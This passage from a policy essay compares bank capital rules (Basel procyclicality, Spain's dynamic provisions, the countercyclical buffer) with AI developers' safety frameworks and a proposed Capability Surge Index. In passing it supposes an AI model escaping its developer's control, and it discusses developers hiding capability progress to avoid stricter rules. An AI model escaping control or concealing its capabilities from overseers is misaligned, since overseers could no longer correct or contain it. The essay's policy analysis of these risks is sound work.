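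Acting on a positive result from either test will cause more false alarms. If each of two tests wrongly finds the ability in 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, about 10% of harmless models will fail at least one. Repeating the positive test would remove many of these errors, and the limits could apply provisionally in the meantime, much as the EU's extra duties do while the Commission considers a provider's objection. A percentage floor is still useful for duties that vary in amount, such as hours of testing or insurance cover, where 58 units give more protection than 40.

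## Requirements that weaken in a boom

An output floor limits how far a bank's own estimates can fall below the regulator's, but honest estimates also move with the economy. In good times few borrowers default, so measured risk falls and the same capital supports more lending. In a slump measured risk rises, just as losses shrink the bank's capital. This tendency of a requirement to loosen as risk builds and tighten once losses occur is called procyclicality.

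### One loan in a boom and a slump

The example is again a company loan with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. In a boom, the bank puts the borrower's default probability at 1%, and the internal-model formula gives a risk weight of about 92%. A recession raises the estimate to 2% and the weight to about 115%. The capital needed per 100 lent rises from 7.4 to 9.2, although the bank has made no new loan and the borrower hasn't missed a payment. A bank with exactly 7.4 of capital must raise another 1.8 or cut its lending by a fifth. When the estimate falls back to 1% in the recovery, 9.2 of capital supports 124 of loans instead of 100.

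Loan losses make the squeeze worse. *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards* (Kashyap and Stein, 2004) gives the example of a bank with 100 of loans and 8 of capital. Loans worth 10 default and the bank loses 45% of their value, which leaves it with 3.5 of capital. Under Basel I's fixed weights, the bank needs 7.2 of capital for the remaining 90 of loans, so it is 3.7 short. If the recession also raises the capital requirement on those loans from 8% to 10%, the bank needs 9 and is 5.5 short. About a third of that shortfall comes from making the weights sensitive to risk.

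A bank that responds by lending less makes itself safer, but if most banks do so at once, sound companies lose access to credit and the recession deepens.

Kashyap and Stein argued that regulators should weigh the cost of bank failures against the value of the loans that banks make. Basel II's formula is meant to keep a bank's chance of failure at the same low level every year. Capital is scarcer in a recession, so banks can keep to that level only by making the whole adjustment through less lending. Kashyap and Stein proposed a family of formulas, with lower capital requirements in recessions. At any one time, risky loans would still need more capital than safe ones, but the general level would vary. Lowering the required ratio from 8% to 6% in a recession would have a similar effect. The loan above would then need 6.9 of capital instead of 9.2.

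Kashyap and Stein argued that even if banks saved up spare capital on their own, it might not be enough for a severe recession, because a prudent bank prepares for the recession it expects and a severe one is by definition worse than that.

Kashyap and Stein estimated how much capital requirements might swing by applying the Basel II formula to a fixed set of companies from December 1998 to December 2002, a period of slowdown in America and Europe. Using Standard & Poor's credit ratings for 3,599 companies, they found that the capital needed for those that hadn't defaulted rose by 31%, and by 44% for investment-grade companies alone. When they used the consulting firm KMV's model, which estimates default risk from share prices, the rise was 83% for investment-grade companies but only 3% for weaker ones, whose requirements were already very high. Results from other simulations varied even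 more. One that they cite, on large American loans, found a rise of about 20% with ratings and 280% with KMV's model. Their research began as consulting for Deutsche Bank, which stood to gain from lower requirements, but later evidence from real lending was consistent with their findings.

### What German banks did after Lehman

*Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2016) uses the same gradual introduction of internal models that exposed the bias in German banks' estimates. The outlook for German companies suddenly worsened when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Capital requirements then rose by about 0.5 per 100 lent on loans already assessed with internal models, but did not change on loans still under fixed weights.

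Banks cut loans under internal models by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans to the same company under fixed weights. If the company had wanted to borrow less, that would have affected both kinds of loan, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Their earlier draft, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2013), has more detail, though its estimates differ slightly. Among the banks with internal models, those with below-median capital cut the affected loans by 2.9% more than the others, which supports the view that the higher requirement forced the cuts. Companies that had borrowed only under internal models also saw their total borrowing fall by 5% to 10% more than companies with only fixed-weight loans, so they had not found enough credit elsewhere.

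The study doesn't establish whether the cuts in lending did more harm than good, since they may have kept some banks solvent. But it shows that a bank's estimates can be too low on average and still rise sharply at the worst time.

### Averages over the cycle and Spain's provisions

One remedy is to estimate default risk over a whole business cycle instead of for the coming year. Basel II asked banks for long-run averages, and rating agencies also try to look past the current state of the economy. The simulation with Standard & Poor's ratings in effect tested this remedy, and requirements still rose by 31% because the agency downgraded many companies during the slowdown. A supervisor who sees only long-run averages also learns less about which borrowers are in trouble now.

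Banks normally set money aside when a particular loan looks likely to go bad. In 2000, Spain introduced "dynamic provisions", which also required banks to set aside part of their profits in good years, by a formula, before anyone knew which loans would fail. Banks could use this fund to cover losses in bad years. At the end of 2008, the authorities lowered the minimum that had to stay in the fund from 33% to 10% of the losses expected over time, so that banks could use more of it.

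In *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) tested the scheme with records of Spanish business loans from 1999 to 2010. Like the German researchers, they compared different banks' lending to the same company. When the rule began, banks that had to set more aside reduced their lending more. But the companies replaced the lost credit within three quarters, and the researchers found no effect on company employment or survival.

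Companies couldn't switch banks as easily during the crisis. If a company's banks had entered the crisis with provisions one percentage point higher, its credit grew by 10 percentage points more and its employment by 2.7 points more. The journal version, *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017), puts the effect on credit at 9 points.

This is the best evidence that building a cushion in a boom can help in a slump. Two of the four authors worked at Spain's central bank, which supervised the banks, but the data are unusually detailed. But the provisions did little to restrain the boom. Spain's economy shrank by 3.7% in 2009, and unemployment later passed 23%.

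### The countercyclical buffer

Basel III introduced a similar idea internationally. National authorities can require extra capital when credit is growing too fast, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and remove the requirement in a downturn. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead, but cuts take effect immediately, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page.

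When setting the buffer, national authorities start with the credit-to-GDP gap, which is a country's ratio of private debt to annual output minus the long-term trend of that ratio. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) suggests a buffer of zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then a straight-line rise to 2.5% at a gap of 10. If debt is 150% of output and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

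The guide can suggest a higher buffer during a recession. If debt is 150% of output and output falls by 4% while debt doesn't change, the ratio rises to about 156%, and the guide suggests a higher buffer unless the trend rises as much. Repullo and Saurina, in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, warned that using the guide mechanically would tend to lower requirements when growth is high and raise them when it is low. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the guide as a robust single indicator of financial weakness across many countries and crises, and argues that some critics misunderstand its purpose. Both positions can be right, since an indicator that warns of a crisis years ahead may be poor at showing when to release the buffer. The Committee leaves the final decision to national authorities.

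Many authorities decided not to act. *The countercyclical capital buffer*, a Norwegian central bank memo by Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), covered 33 advanced economies. By the end of 2019, 15 of them had announced a buffer above zero, and eight of these had announced 2% or more. Officials relied more on their own judgement than on the guide.

Only eight of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a positive buffer or had announced one when the pandemic began. Six released it in full, one reduced it and one left it unchanged, according to the Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021). In some of the report's statistical tests, banks whose buffer fell lent more than other banks, but other tests showed no clear effect. Governments were also supporting borrowers at the time. About half of the authorities that answered a survey thought the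 buffer had been too low before the pandemic.

The pandemic tested only the release of the buffer, because the shock didn't come from a credit boom. Several countries have since decided to keep a buffer in normal times as well, so that they can release it whatever the cause of the next shock. The Basel Committee reported in November 2024 that authorities with such a policy had found it helpful.

### What the cycle is in AI

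A borrower's default risk rises and falls, but the capability of the best AI models has mostly risen. A weighted capability score would rise too, so a developer's duties would not automatically loosen in a boom as a bank's do.

Competition could loosen AI developers' safety requirements in a boom. When progress is fast, a developer that spends a month on safeguards loses more of its lead, even though the safeguards matter more because the models are more dangerous. Banks' requirements fell without anyone changing the rules, but an AI company that wants to loosen its requirements has to rewrite its framework or use an exception in it. Outsiders can at least see this if the company publishes the change.

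Some AI developers' safety policies include exceptions that can weaken safeguards when competitors lack similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is less specific. Under it, the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed for lower safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures.

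The reasoning behind these clauses is that a company's safeguards prevent little harm if a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. This is partly right for misuse. But once several models are unprotected, every developer can truthfully claim that its own safeguards would make little difference, even though the harm would be much smaller if all of them kept their safeguards. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a second poorly controlled model adds a separate chance of disaster even if a rival's model might already escape its developer's control.

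OpenAI's conditions are stricter than simply allowing it to match rivals, but they may not stop safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose three developers rate their safeguards at 10, 9 and 5 on a common scale, and the first two may lower theirs to one point above the weakest rival's. Both can drop to 6, so the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. A legal schedule of duties would prevent this because each developer's duties would depend on its own capability score, not on its rivals' behaviour.

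Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Mehta notes that version 3.0 replaced such commitments with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety plans, and Risk Reports, which give its assessments of risk. Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

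The case against the change is that a promise to pause is worth little if the company can drop it once pausing becomes expensive. Mehta thinks the change makes it more urgent to have formal shutdown plans for dangerous models, like the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could be wound up safely.

Anthropic is right that one company's pause doesn't stop the others. But a pause commitment that applies only when rivals also pause gives no protection in a race, when it would be most useful. The change also has legal consequences, because California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A developer that removes a commitment is no longer legally required to keep it, although it has to publish a justification.

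### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta would tighten requirements when the frontier advances quickly and relax them when it slows. His trigger is the Capability Surge Index, which plays the part of the credit-to-GDP gap. It has three inputs:

- the recent growth of the combined Effective Compute-at-Risk (compute times autonomy times reach) of the most important AI companies
- the number of models that cross thresholds in tests of dangerous capabilities
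- the pace of improvement on standard tests of AI agents

Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining them. A public authority would have to respond to the index and explain its decision, but could decide against tightening. He concedes that the index can't distinguish real acceleration from racing or the spread of ideas. He replies that the credit gap can't distinguish a dangerous credit boom from healthy financial growth either.

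The first input inherits the flaw in Mehta's scales for autonomy and reach. Because those scales are relative, they would not change in a surge shared by all companies, which is what the index should detect.

The speed of progress is also harder to measure than the level of capability. Mehta wants a measurement window of weeks to a few quarters, because AI moves faster than credit. The frontier has been rising by about 3.5 points a quarter on the Epoch index. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.8, if their errors are independent. If progress doubled to 7 points a quarter, the extra 3.5 points would be only slightly larger than that standard error. The doubling would be clear over a year, but by then the surge might be over. A regulator could use the quarterly figure as a reason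 to test more, and wait for stronger evidence before imposing expensive duties.

### Relaxing when progress slows

A slower pace doesn't make existing models less capable. Suppose a regulator requires 10 hours of testing for every point a model scores above 100, and adds 5% for each point by which the frontier's rise over the past year exceeds 10:

| Year | Frontier score | Rise over the year | Basic hours | Hours with the surge addition |
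|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 170 | 20 | 700 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 174 | 4 | 740 | 740 |

In the third year, a developer does 310 fewer hours of testing on a more capable model. This is defensible if the extra hours were for problems that ease when progress slows. When progress is fast, testers have little time to learn what new models can do, and defenders have little time to fix the flaws those models find. Both can catch up in a slower year. But a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a slow year, so the basic requirement and any fixed limits should stay in place.

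Mehta argues for relaxing requirements partly on political grounds. He expects a system that visibly loosens during plateaus to survive changes of government better than one that only tightens. A temporary addition to the requirements would allow that loosening without changing the basic duties.

The banking precedent for this kind of relaxation is weak. Regulators release the countercyclical buffer in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. After a serious AI incident, a regulator would hardly want fewer safeguards. Mehta's relaxation resembles a gradual reduction of the buffer in quiet times, and Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found no country that had tried one. Under Norway's framework, the buffer should not fall automatically when financial imbalances recede, because the risk of a sharp downturn may still be high.

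Spain's provisions suggest a closer parallel. In quiet periods, developers could pay for things that take time to build, such as trained testers, secure test facilities and an emergency fund, and use them when progress speeds up or something goes wrong.

### Whether developers would rush or hide progress

Mehta recognises that developers might hurry to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply, or conceal that they have passed it. A year's notice, which banks can get before a higher buffer applies, would encourage them to hurry. Applying the higher requirement to models already in use would remove most of the benefit of releasing early, though developers would need some time to do the extra testing. Mehta's remedies include raising requirements gradually and letting developers help set the thresholds. Gradual increases should help, because a developer gains little by releasing a model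 just before a small increase. Involving developers may make the rules more acceptable to them, but it also gives them a chance to set the thresholds too high.

An industry-wide index is a weak deterrent to racing. If five developers each improve by 10 points a year and one speeds up to 30, the average annual gain rises only to 14. The company that sped up faces the same increase in requirements as the four that didn't, and may benefit if its rivals find the extra testing harder to afford. A better rule would add a charge based on each developer's own pace.

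That would give developers a stronger reason to hide progress, which they could do by keeping their best models internal or delaying the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. Besides Mehta's audits and penalties, the scheme would need a fixed timetable for tests, because the index includes a threshold crossing only after someone has run the test. Compute is the easiest input to check, because a regulator can compare a developer's reported compute with its purchases of chips and electricity.

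The authority's freedom to ignore the index may be a bigger weakness than gaming. Bank regulators had the same freedom, and 18 of the 33 countries in the Norwegian memo had not announced a positive buffer by the end of 2019. Spain's provisions grew by formula, so no official had to declare a popular boom dangerous. An AI rule could also raise requirements automatically as the index rises, unless the authority publishes its reasons for stopping the increase.
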